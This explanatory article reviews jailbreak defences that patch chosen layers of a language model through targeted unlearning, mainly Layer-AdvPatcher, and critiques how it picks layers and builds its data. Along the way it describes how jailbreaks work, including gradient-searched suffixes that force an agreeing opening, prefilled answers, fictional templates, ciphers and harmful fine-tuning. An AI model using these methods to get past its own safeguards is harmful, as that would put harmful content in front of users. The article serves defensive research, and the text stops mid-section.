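# Jailbreak defences that patch specific model layers through targeted unlearning

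## What is a layer-level unlearning patch, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A layer-level unlearning patch is a lasting change to a small part of a language model, meant to stop the model from complying with harmful requests. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Researchers look for the layers that give the most probability to words of agreement, such as "sure", when the request is harmful. They train a copy of the model to write harmful answers, then train the chosen layers of the original to make those answers less likely. This last step is a form of unlearning, which means training a model to weaken a behaviour or a piece of knowledge without retraining the model from scratch. *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (Ouyang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the computational linguistics conference NAACL, presents one such method, called Layer-AdvPatcher.

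A layer-level unlearning patch is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a safety-trained model answer requests it would normally refuse. Defending against jailbreaks is harder than creating them. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *SoK* and found fewer and less varied studies of defence than of attack, which they attributed to an attacker needing only one path that works.

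### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text, as Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, explains for readers outside computer science. If *x* is the prompt and *y* an answer of *T* tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

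$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor depends on the preceding tokens, so if something supplies an opening that the model would rarely choose itself, a long stretch of otherwise improbable text can become probable.

A language model turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token by passing it through a stack of layers. Ouyang and colleagues tested two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, each with 32 layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a long list of numbers, which every layer revises using two sets of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The attention weights move information between tokens. They turn each token's vector into a query, which represents the information relevant to that token, a key, which represents the kind of information the token contains, and a value, which holds the information itself.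 The more closely one token's query matches another's key, the more of the second token's value is added to the first token's vector. The feed-forward weights, also called MLP (multilayer perceptron) weights, then transform each token's vector separately. According to Barolo, the feed-forward weights make up about two-thirds of a model's parameters.

Each of these components adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector is a running sum that accumulates from layer to layer. A final decoding step turns the last vector into probabilities for the next token. An edit can also change only part of a layer. The Layer-AdvPatcher patch for Mistral changes the query and value weights of two layers, along with a rescaling step at each layer's input, and leaves the much larger feed-forward part unchanged.

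### Why the opening words matter

In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, described an attack designed to make a model begin its answer by agreeing to a harmful request. They kept the request unchanged and appended a suffix, a string of extra tokens. A program searched for the suffix that made an affirmative opening most probable, guided by gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would shift the output. Zou and colleagues credited the idea of forcing an affirmative opening to earlier work by Wei and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues, and saw their own contribution as combining it with an automatic search. Suffixes optimised on two small open models also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Matt Fredrikson, one of the four authors, said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers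 Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* that they had no convincing way to stop the attack.

An affirmative opening is a convenient target because the attacker need not know what the harmful answer will contain. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) explains much of why so small a target is enough. On a set of harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version of the same model, which had received no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure fell to 2.1%. Refusals in ordinary text tend to continue as refusals, and the base model had already learned that pattern.

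Qi and colleagues also compared the safety-trained model with its base version token by token along harmful answers. The two differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less afterwards, so safety training had mostly changed how answers begin. The researchers attribute this to the training itself, because people who write example answers have no reason to write a refusal that follows a harmful beginning, and a model that learns to open with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful text that a later stage of training would penalise.

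The weakness persists. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that a leading open-weight model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they wrote the opening of its answer. Training can affect text beyond the opening, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. The method also held up better when an attacker supplied the opening.

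*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a defence can gain quite a lot by changing only the opening of a response. Under a successful attack, "Sure" is the most likely first word, but the first words of a refusal remain among the likeliest alternatives. The defence raises the probability of the refusal words for the first two tokens and then lets the model continue as usual. On Vicuna, a model with weak safety training, it cut the success of the suffix attack from 100% to 4%. But in 31 of 250 responses the model first refused and then complied anyway. The opening influences the rest of the answer but doesn't determine it, and a harmful answer can also start without any word of agreement. Both limits matter when choosing what a patch should unlearn. Layer-AdvPatcher uses affirmative tokens to choose its layers but trains away the whole harmful answer, so its effect could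 extend beyond the first words.

### Attacks, request sets and measures

Six kinds of attack recur in tests of these defences.

| Attack | How it works | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient-guided search for a suffix; the 2023 attack of Zou and colleagues | The weights of the target, or of a similar model |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search that mutates and recombines whole prompts | The weights of the target |
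| PAIR | A second language model rewrites the request in the light of the target's replies | Ordinary chat access |
| DeepInception | A ready-made fictional template surrounds the request | Ordinary chat access |
| Prefilling | The attacker writes the first words of the model's answer | Control over the start of the answer |
| Simple ciphers | An encoding such as Base64 or Leetspeak disguises the request | Ordinary chat access |

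GCG and prefilling both act on the start of the answer, whereas a cipher changes how the request is written. Prefilling is difficult for any defence that focuses on affirmative tokens, because the attacker supplies those tokens and the model doesn't have to choose them. Some evaluations leave prefilling out, including the 2026 review by Xu and colleagues, which excludes it as an external manipulation on the grounds that a test should measure the model's own behaviour.

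The requests come from shared lists. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with their attack, has 520 requests. Ouyang and colleagues used 80% of these for training and the other 104 for testing, so a good result on AdvBench is weak evidence that their defence works on unfamiliar kinds of harm. HEx-PHI has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 prohibited categories. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) assembled the broadest of the three, *HarmBench*, which has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and the rest with images. They set 410 aside for testing and asked developers not to tune their attacks or defences on those.

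Two measures appear throughout. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attack prompts that count as having obtained compliance. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's answer to the *i*-th of *N* prompts, *y* is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and *c* is a classifier that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Nearly everything depends on *c*. In the SafeDecoding tests *c* is a list of refusal phrases, and any answer that contains none of them counts as a success for the attacker, including an answer that is off the subject or makes no sense. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether the answer was harmful. Ouyang and colleagues report ASR without defining it. Even the length of the answer matters: Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens a model generates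 before the check can change the ASR by up to 30%, which makes comparisons between papers close to meaningless unless the settings match.

The harmfulness score is meant to catch what a list of refusal phrases misses. A judge model, usually GPT-4, rates each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and researchers report the average. This score and the ASR can diverge. When Xu and colleagues tested a defence that splits the words of a prompt into smaller pieces, the ASR of DeepInception on Llama-2 rose from 10% to 40%, while the harmfulness score barely changed, from 1.18 to 1.16. The model used its stock refusals less often, but its answers were no more harmful on average. Unlearning can plausibly have the same effect, because it makes harmful text less likely without necessarily replacing it with a clear refusal.

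### How a patch differs from other defences

A filter inspects a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. Filters are the most widely used defence in commercial products, according to Mazeika and colleagues, but each one tends to catch a particular kind of attack. In the SafeDecoding tests on Vicuna, a filter that rejects improbable text cut GCG's success rate to 0%, because GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, but left AutoDAN's and PAIR's at 88%. Another filter, Self-Examination, prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is harmful.

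Prompt-based defences change the text the model receives. Self-Reminder, for example, adds an instruction to behave responsibly around the user's request. On Vicuna, it reduced GCG's attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 42% but had no effect on DeepInception's. Such defences are easy to add, but anyone who runs the model on their own machine can remove them just as easily. A weight patch stays in the model when someone downloads it. However, Qi and colleagues raised the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9% with six steps of training on 100 harmful examples, and a patch does not prevent someone who downloads the model from doing the same.

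Ordinary refusal training is the method most similar to a patch, since it also changes the weights. It pairs harmful requests with good refusals and makes those refusals more likely, usually by training the whole model. A patch instead makes harmful answers less likely and changes only a few chosen layers. Ouyang and colleagues conjecture that a small group of layers contributes most to unsafe answers, and that training the others puts general knowledge at risk for little gain in safety. Refusal training can also make a model less useful. As part of SafeDecoding, Xu and colleagues trained a copy of Vicuna on at most 72 examples of refusal. It resisted most attacks, but its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general usefulness, dropped from 6.70 to 3.46 because it had begun to refuse harmless requests. This training was small and hasty, so the result is better evidence of the danger than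 of what a careful developer would achieve.

A patch also adds no work when the model is in use. Another defence in the same tests, which rewrites every request before the model answers it, more than doubled the time Llama-2 took per token. But each model needs its own patch, and new attacks may require new ones. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) makes the same criticism of training-based defences in general, and proposes detecting jailbreaks from signals inside the layers without changing the weights. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that Self-Examination and rewriting, which they class as prompt-based, gave better safety results than editing. They defend the patch by arguing that those methods leave the harmful content in the parameters, and suggest using both together.

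### The three steps of Layer-AdvPatcher

Ouyang and colleagues first choose which layers to edit by running 100 harmful prompts through the model and giving each layer a toxic score, which is the average probability of affirmative tokens at that layer. Then, in a step they call self-exposure, they tune the highest-scoring layer in a copy of the model until the copy complies with harmful prompts, and they collect its answers. Finally, they train that layer and its close neighbours in the original model to make the collected answers less likely, while another part of the training objective keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was. They edited layers 29 and 30 in Mistral and layers 30 and 31 in Llama-2, which are at or near the end of each model.

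## How are the layers to patch found?

A language model normally decodes only its last layer's output into word probabilities. To score the other layers, Ouyang and colleagues apply the same decoding step to each layer's output. The resulting layer readout estimates the next word if processing stopped at that layer. Most researchers call this technique the logit lens, a name that the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces to a 2020 blog post.

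The technique is possible because every layer produces a vector of the same length. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which applies readouts to fake-news detection, gives the calculation as

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

where *h*ₗ is the vector that layer ℓ produces for the last token of the prompt, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before decoding, and *W*ᵤ is a matrix that gives each token in the vocabulary a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. At the last layer, the readout is the model's real output. At earlier layers it is an approximation, since it skips all the remaining layers. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers may overwrite the top word in a readout, and that information the model relies on later may not appear among the top words at all.

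### The toxic score

Ouyang and colleagues compiled by hand a list of ten word stems that signal agreement: "absolute", "certain", "definite", "glad", "course", "sure", "yes", "happy", "delight" and "please". A layer's toxic score adds up the probabilities of these words in its readout and averages the total over the 100 harmful prompts, which come from AdvBench:

$$S_{\mathrm{toxic}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\;\sum_{t \in T} P_\ell(t \mid x_j)$$

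Here *N* is the number of prompts, *T* is the word list, and *P*ₗ(*t* | *x*ⱼ) is the probability that the readout of layer ℓ gives to word *t* after the *j*-th prompt.

The example below has two layers and three prompts. All the probabilities are invented.

| Layer | Prompt | "sure" | "yes" | Other eight stems | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
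| 12 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

$$S_{\mathrm{toxic}}(12) = \frac{0.06 + 0.03 + 0.03}{3} = 0.04 \qquad S_{\mathrm{toxic}}(30) = \frac{0.48 + 0.03 + 0.09}{3} = 0.20$$

Layer 30 scores five times as high as layer 12, so the method would select layer 30. But a single prompt accounts for four-fifths of layer 30's total, and the two layers score the same on prompt 2. An average over 100 prompts could hide the same kind of imbalance.

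In the real models, Ouyang and colleagues found that the score generally rises with depth and is much larger only in layers near the end. They attribute this clear separation to having chosen their word list carefully. This is slightly worrying, because it suggests that a different list might have led to different layers. The name "toxic score" also overstates what the formula measures, since a layer can score highly without containing anything harmful.

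### Peaks in one place, edits in another

The published layer numbers don't fit well with the rule of editing the highest-scoring layer and its close neighbours. The numbers in an earlier draft, which Ouyang and colleagues submitted to the same conference in October 2024, fit it much better.

| | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest toxic scores, draft | around layer 30 | around layer 31 |
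| Highest toxic scores, published paper | layer 28, counted from 0 | layers 21–24 |
| Layers edited, both versions | 29–30 | 30–31 |

For Mistral, numbering can explain the difference. Programmers often number from 0, which makes layer 28 the 29th layer. If the edited layers are numbered from 1, the patch covers the peak and the layer after it. Numbering can't explain the difference for Llama-2, where the nearest edited layer is five to seven layers after the nearest peak, depending on which of the numbers start from 0. Layers 21 to 24 are also only about three-quarters of the way through the model, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that only layers near the end score highly.

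According to the published figure's caption, toxic scores "around these unlearned layers" drop after the patch. In Llama-2, this can't apply to layers 21 to 24 if the patch changed only layers 30 and 31, because a layer's output for a given prompt depends only on its own weights and those of earlier layers. Either the caption refers to a drop at later layers, or some of the layer numbers are wrong.

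Ouyang and colleagues reported the same attack results for their patch in the draft and the final paper, but the figure of toxic scores changed. They probably recalculated the scores after finishing the experiments and kept their original choice of layers, which would explain the mismatch. If so, the Llama-2 results come from patching layers that the published scores would not have selected, and they provide little evidence about whether the scoring step works.

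### Where the idea of toxic layers comes from

Ouyang and colleagues credit the observation that certain layers favour affirmative words to the developers of Layer-specific Editing (LED), a related defence, and to Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*. But Wang and colleagues didn't measure affirmative words. For each attack prompt they took a safe answer and an unsafe one, ran both through the model, and looked for the layer where the two resulting vectors were furthest apart:

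$$\ell_{\mathrm{toxic}} = \underset{\ell}{\arg\max}\; \lVert h_\ell^{\mathrm{safe}} - h_\ell^{\mathrm{unsafe}} \rVert_2$$

They chose this measure because they think the harm in an answer lies in its overall meaning rather than in particular words. A list of ten words brings back the dependence on specific tokens that they had tried to avoid.

The two measures also peak at different layers. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Wang and colleagues found the largest difference at layer 29 for 1,147 of 1,350 test prompts, at layer 30 for 182 and at layer 32 for 21. In Mistral-7B-v0.1, it was at layer 32, the last one, for every prompt. The published toxic scores peak at least three layers earlier in both cases, although the Mistral comparison involves different versions of the model. Distance is also an imperfect sign of toxicity because each layer adds to a running sum, so the difference between any two answers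 may well grow with depth even if both are harmless. Comparing pairs of harmless answers would show how much of the distance is due to harm.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the choice of layer matters. Their method, DINM, changes part of the feed-forward weights in one layer to make a safe answer more likely, and appends a short instruction to every request. They edited several layers of Mistral in turn and measured how often the model gave safe answers after each edit, averaged over five kinds of test.

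| Layer of Mistral edited | Average share of safe answers |
|---|---|
| None (appended instruction only) | 71.64% |
| 1 | 67.88% |
| 15 | 76.73% |
| 31 | 77.57% |
| 32 (chosen by the distance measure) | 96.55% |

Wang and colleagues concluded that the results improve as the edit gets closer to the chosen layer. The figures support this only weakly, because layers 15 and 31 gave almost the same results and nearly all the gain appears at layer 32. Their main comparison also used layer 1, the worst of the three alternatives, to represent a randomly chosen layer. The advantage was smaller in Llama-2, where 88.59% of answers were safe after editing the located layer and 80.26% after editing a random one. These tests are still much better evidence than a readout, because they involve changing a layer and observing the effect. But they support the distance measure only in combination with DINM's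 way of editing. Since the measure gave the last layer for every Mistral prompt, a fixed rule of editing the last layer would have done just as well there.

Another measurement by Wang and colleagues casts some doubt on whether the toxicity resides in the chosen layer. They trained a classifier on toxic online comments and used it to estimate the toxicity of Mistral's edited weights. The estimate fell by only 2.72%, although the edit and the appended instruction together raised the average share of safe answers in generalisation tests from 47.30% to 96.84%. This difference suggests that the classifier missed most of what mattered to the model's behaviour. The researchers describe their account of the mechanism as hypothetical and their method of locating toxic layers as relatively simple.

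### Does a layer that shows "sure" cause it?

A high toxic score means that affirmative words are prominent in a layer's readout, but an earlier layer may have put them there. The readout decodes the whole running sum up to that point. Suppose that layer 29 in the invented example had a score of 0.19. Layer 30 would have raised the score by only 0.01, yet it would still rank first. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a measure that isolates each layer's own part, called direct logit attribution. It decodes only what one layer adds to the sum:

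$$\text{contribution of layer } \ell = W_U\,(h_\ell - h_{\ell-1})$$

A layer that only passes on a "sure" from earlier layers would have a high toxic score but a contribution close to zero. But contribution measures only a layer's direct effect on the output. An early layer that marks a request as acceptable might therefore have almost no contribution, even if it leads later layers to produce "sure".

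The rise in scores towards the end of a model is also weak evidence that the last layers cause the output. The last few readouts converge on the real output, so they show any word the model is about to produce, wherever in the model it was chosen. *U-Space* (2026), a study of how uncertainty arises in language models, notes that the final layers mostly encode the output token. If researchers scored a refusing model for words such as "sorry" and "cannot", the last layers would probably score highest again, and by the same reasoning would count as the source of its refusals.

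Low scores in early layers are no more informative. The logit lens assumes that every layer represents words as the final layer does, and early layers often don't. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains that their vectors have not yet been rotated into the coordinates that the decoding step requires. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), tokens from outside the thousand most frequent dominated the top predictions in early layers, probably because there are tens of thousands of such tokens. The researchers concluded that these predictions are hard to trust. When probability is spread this widely, ten chosen words get very little of it. An early layer could therefore contribute greatly to compliance and still have a toxic score near zero.

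The problem also affects later layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) showed that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically favours some words over others until the very end of the network. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the technique fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. A spike in the middle of Llama-2 could therefore partly reflect a bias towards the listed words at those layers. Researchers now tend to use the technique cautiously. For example, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, restricts its readouts to the last ten layers and treats them as a sign of what can be decoded there rather than as direct evidence of cause.

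One simple check would be to compute the same score on harmless prompts. The formula uses only harmful ones, so a high score could mean that a layer favours agreement with harmful requests or that it favours polite, cooperative openings in general. The word list makes this problem worse, because "happy", "glad" and "please" are common in ordinary helpful answers, and "please" can also begin a warning or a refusal. "Course" is presumably there for "of course", but that phrase begins with "of", so the stem would add little at the point where the answer begins. Subtracting each layer's score on harmless prompts from its score on harmful ones would remove at least the effect of general politeness, along with much of any fixed bias in the readout.

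Ouyang and colleagues call the prompts used in this measurement jailbreak prompts, but AdvBench is a list of plain harmful requests with no attack added, and the unpatched Llama-2 complied with none of those in the test set. For that model, the score therefore probably reflects traces of agreement during refusals, which may differ from what happens during a successful jailbreak. The published figure is consistent with this. It shows a spike at layers 21 to 24, so the probability of affirmative words falls again afterwards, possibly because later layers replace them with words of refusal. The patch would then be changing layers that were already working correctly. Comparing the results for prompts that succeed as jailbreaks with those for the same requests without the attack would help to test this explanation.

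Better readouts now exist, though they don't remove the difficulty. The tuned lens adds a learned correction at each layer, which makes its predictions more accurate than those of the logit lens. But it tends to skip ahead to the final answer instead of showing the intermediate steps, according to a criticism that *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* relays, and that is a serious drawback for anyone trying to find where an answer comes from. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, replaces the skipped layers with an estimate of their average effect:

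$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,h_\ell)\big)$$

The matrix *J*ₗ describes how, averaged over many texts, a small change in the vector at layer ℓ alters the final vectors at that position and later ones. The logit lens is the special case in which *J*ₗ leaves the vector unchanged. Computing the matrices is an extra step, but each reading then takes one matrix multiplication. The lens that uses *J*ₗ comes closer to measuring cause because it estimates how a layer's output affects the final result. It is still an approximation, and *U-Space* reports that it works best between the first third of the network and the final layers. It could therefore help check the spike at layers 21 to 24 in Llama-2, but it would add little at layers 30 and 31.

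Researchers have to intervene on a layer to establish that it causes affirmative openings, for instance by switching it off or by copying its output from one run of the model into another. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) separates methods that only describe a model's internals from methods that intervene on them, and notes that descriptive methods often supply the targets for intervention. The logit lens only reads a layer's output, so it can suggest where to intervene but can't replace the intervention. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, researchers first trained a classifier on each layer's signals to separate jailbreak prompts from harmless ones, and stated that success at a layer is not evidence that the layer causes the jailbreak. They then made a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training skip the layers with the strongest signals, which blocked 78% of jailbreak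 attempts and preserved the model's normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts. Compliance evidently depended on those layers in some way, although skipping a layer can also stop a harmful answer by disrupting processing that any detailed answer needs.

A successful patch would leave some of the same doubt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that changing a behaviour through an intervention is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it. But a developer building a defence may only need to know which layers to edit to reduce jailbreaks with the least damage. Trying the same edit at different layers tests this more directly than any readout can.

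## How does the model produce the data it will unlearn?

Researchers first need a forget set, a collection of harmful answers that the patch should make less likely. A safety-trained model would supply few of these answers because it refuses most harmful requests. Ouyang and colleagues use self-exposure, in which they tune a copy of the model to comply and collect its answers.

### Tuning one layer of a copy

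The copy needs examples of compliance to learn from. Ouyang and colleagues take the 416 requests in their training share of AdvBench and pair each with an answer made up of an affirmative opening, a transition that acknowledges the request without containing anything harmful, and the harmful content itself. The base versions of the two chat models, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-2-7B, generate the harmful content because they have had less safety training and refuse less often.

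The next step is to tune the copy on these pairs, changing only the layer with the highest toxic score:

$$\theta^{(\ell)}_{\mathrm{harm}} = \underset{\theta^{(\ell)}}{\arg\min}\; -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log P_{\theta^{(\ell)}}(Y_j \mid X_j)$$

Here θ⁽ˡ⁾ stands for the weights of the chosen layer, *X*ⱼ for the *j*-th request, *Y*ⱼ for its compliant answer and *N* for the number of pairs. The loss falls as the copy gives the answers more probability. This is the usual objective for fine-tuning a language model, but only the chosen layer is updated. The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the affirmative opening contributes only a few terms and most of the training signal comes from the rest of the answer.

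Ouyang and colleagues describe harmful knowledge as stored in the toxic layers, but successful tuning wouldn't establish this. The other 31 layers keep their original weights, and the tuned layer could just be letting the copy use knowledge stored in them. Tuning different layers in turn and comparing how readily each copy complies would help to distinguish the two explanations. It is also unclear which layer they tuned in Llama-2, because the published scores don't match the layers they patched.

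### Dropping tokens from the prompts

Once the copy complies, Ouyang and colleagues give it altered versions of the harmful prompts. They delete a few tokens at random from each one, in order to draw out more varied answers:

$$n_{\mathrm{drop}} = \max\big(1, \lfloor \alpha n \rfloor\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt, α is the share to delete (usually 0.1), and the half-brackets mean rounding down. For a prompt of 20 tokens, α*n* is 2, so the rule deletes two tokens. There are 190 ways to choose the two, and this number depends heavily on the length of the prompt.

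| Tokens in the prompt | α × *n* | Tokens deleted | Possible versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 | 1 | 8 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 2 | 190 |
| 35 | 3.5 | 3 | 6,545 |

Each altered prompt then goes into the forget set with the copy's answer to it.

The rule ignores meaning, so every token in a 20-token prompt has the same one-in-ten chance of deletion. If the harm in a request depends on a single token, about a tenth of the altered prompts may no longer ask for anything clearly harmful, and the patch would be trained to suppress acceptable answers. A judge model could filter out these prompts. The altered prompts also remain very close to the originals. They introduce no new subjects, and they don't look much like jailbreaks, most of which add text to a request or rewrite it.

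Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) vary the prompts in *Eraser*, a defence that applies unlearning to the whole model, by putting random tokens before and after each harmful request. They draw new tokens on every pass through the data, to imitate the way a jailbreak surrounds a request. They tested this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with AIM, a fixed jailbreak prompt written by hand. AIM succeeded on 19.61% of AdvBench requests against the original model, on 3.84% after unlearning without the random tokens, and on 0.57% with them. The tokens evidently helped, reducing AIM's successes by 17 out of 520 requests, but most of the improvement came from the rest of the training.

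### Why use the model's own answers?

A model can comply with a request in many ways, and a fixed forget set contains only a few of them. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so when training lowers some, others must rise. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) attributes false signs of forgetting to a "squeezing effect", in which probability moves to other answers that were already likely. These may be rewordings of the text the model was supposed to forget. Its method therefore makes the model unlearn its own likely answers along with the original targets.

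*Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) gives a different reason for having the model generate the data. Researchers usually can't see a model's training text, so they can't be sure that an outside dataset represents what the model has learned. The paper's method prompts the model on the topic to be forgotten and collects the responses. This is much simpler than self-exposure, but it works only when the model doesn't refuse to answer.

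The data in Layer-AdvPatcher are only partly self-generated. The base model from which the chat model was trained writes the harmful content of the seed answers, and the tuning objective rewards the copy for reproducing it. One layer of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 200 million weights, which is probably enough to memorise much of 416 answers. If the copy did so, its forget set would largely repeat the base model's text. However, the base model shares most of the chat model's knowledge, and the copy differs from the original chat model in only one layer. The data therefore seem to express the chat model's own knowledge in the base model's style. Measuring how much the copy's answers overlap with the seed answers would show how much of the text comes from the base model.

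The bigger gap, in my reading of the method's logic, would be between the copy and a model under attack.

The copy shows how the model might answer a plain request with one layer changed, whereas a jailbroken model answers a disguised request with its original weights. A fictional template such as DeepInception may produce harmful text that looks nothing like the three-part seed answers. Collecting the original model's answers to successful jailbreaks would capture such text directly. Lu and colleagues considered using red teams, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, to collect harmful answers, but rejected this as slow and laborious. Automated attacks such as PAIR would reduce the work.

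The copy also generates all its answers before unlearning starts, although the original model's likely answers change during training. For this reason, *JPU* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) renews its attack prompts throughout training, which it found worked better than using a fixed set.

### Does more varied data help?

Ouyang and colleagues compared three forget sets. The first was the AdvBench training split, and the second was an augmented set written by a model they had tuned on that split. The third was a diversified set, ten times larger, in which they replaced the affirmative tokens with other tokens they considered toxic. The diversified set gave a lower attack success rate than the augmented set when they edited layer 27, but a higher one when they edited layer 28.

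They suggest that the diversified data helped at layer 27 but caused layer 28 to overfit, meaning that it adapted too closely to the training examples and handled new ones worse. This is possible, but it isn't obvious why two neighbouring layers of the same size and design would respond so differently, and more varied data usually reduces overfitting. The size of the set may matter more than its variety here. If each run made the same number of passes through its data, the larger set would have involved ten times as much training, and too much unlearning can damage a model.

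Chance explains the reversal at least as well. If the two sets were equally effective, each would do better at one layer about half the time through random variation. If the comparison used the 104 AdvBench test requests, an attack success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about five percentage points, before counting variation between training runs. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show whether the reversal is real.

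Even a real difference would be little evidence about self-exposure. The diversified set changed the affirmative words, so the comparison doesn't test random dropping. Ouyang and colleagues focus on the two augmented sets, but the comparison with the plain AdvBench split matters more because it bears on whether tuning a harmful copy is worth the effort. They also attribute the patch's advantage over ordinary unlearning on Llama-2 to varied data, but the two methods also differ in which layers they change.

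Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide somewhat better evidence about variety in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*. They had language models write textbook passages on a topic and used these to make other models forget it. They then removed steps from the writing process, which made the passages more alike, and scored the results for both forgetting and preserved general ability. The score fell from 17.83 to between 12.71 and 14.17 for biosecurity and from 28.05 to 21.67 for the Harry Potter novels, but hardly changed for cybersecurity. Variety therefore seems to help with some subjects and not others. However, these tests measured knowledge through multiple-choice questions, and a model could lose that knowledge without becoming harder to jailbreak.

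### Do the answers have to come from the model?

Lu and colleagues argue that a defence doesn't need the model's own harmful knowledge. Different answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so making the model forget one may make it forget the rest. They took harmful answers from a publicly available model without safety training and used them to train Llama-2-7B-Chat.

They also replaced the answers with random tokens to check whether the content of the answers mattered. They ran the training both with and without its two other goals, preserving general knowledge and preserving existing refusals.

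| Text unlearned | Other goals included | AIM success rate | Average score on seven general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 19.61% | 63.59 |
| Random tokens | No | 5.38% | 61.65 |
| Random tokens | Yes | 19.03% | 63.61 |
| Harmful answers | No | 0.00% | 62.24 |
| Harmful answers | Yes | 0.57% | 63.76 |

Unlearning meaningless text blocked most AIM attacks, apparently because it damaged the model's ability to follow any instructions. This protection disappeared once the other training goals restored that ability, but the protection from unlearning harmful answers remained. This is good evidence that the content of a forget set matters, and the same control would be valuable for Layer-AdvPatcher. The result also shows that another model's answers can be enough, at least against AIM. But Lu and colleagues didn't run the same training on Llama-2's own harmful answers,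 so those could still work better.

Zhu and colleagues did make a comparison of this kind, but for unlearning knowledge rather than jailbreaks. They compared passages written by the model that was to unlearn them, by a different model of similar size, and by GPT-4o-mini. Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same model that Ouyang and colleagues patched, wrote passages that worked as well as GPT-4o-mini's or better. Llama-3-8B did worse with its own biosecurity passages. A model's own text can evidently be good enough, but it had no consistent advantage in these results.

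*Exclusive Unlearning* (Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for self-generated data. Its method makes a model forget nearly everything outside one field, such as medicine. The model writes the requests and answers that it will unlearn, and none of them needs to be harmful. Unlearning this text produced stronger forgetting than unlearning passages from Wikipedia or the Pile, a large general collection of text.

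Shortening the self-written requests mattered more than shortening the answers. When Sasaki and colleagues cut the requests from 64 tokens to 16, jailbreak success on a small Llama model rose from almost zero to 33.0% on one test set and 39.9% on another. Cutting the answers from 128 tokens to 16 made almost no difference. If this holds for targeted defences too, a wider range of requests would probably help Layer-AdvPatcher more than further variations on its answers, and random dropping provides little of that range. However, a method that tries to forget almost everything needs broad coverage, so a narrower patch may depend on it less.

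Sasaki and colleagues also tested SKU, an earlier defence that resembles self-exposure more closely. It trains a harmful copy of the model, but subtracts the copy's weight changes from the original instead of collecting its answers:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{SKU}} = \theta_0 - s\,(\theta_{\mathrm{bad}} - \theta_0)$$

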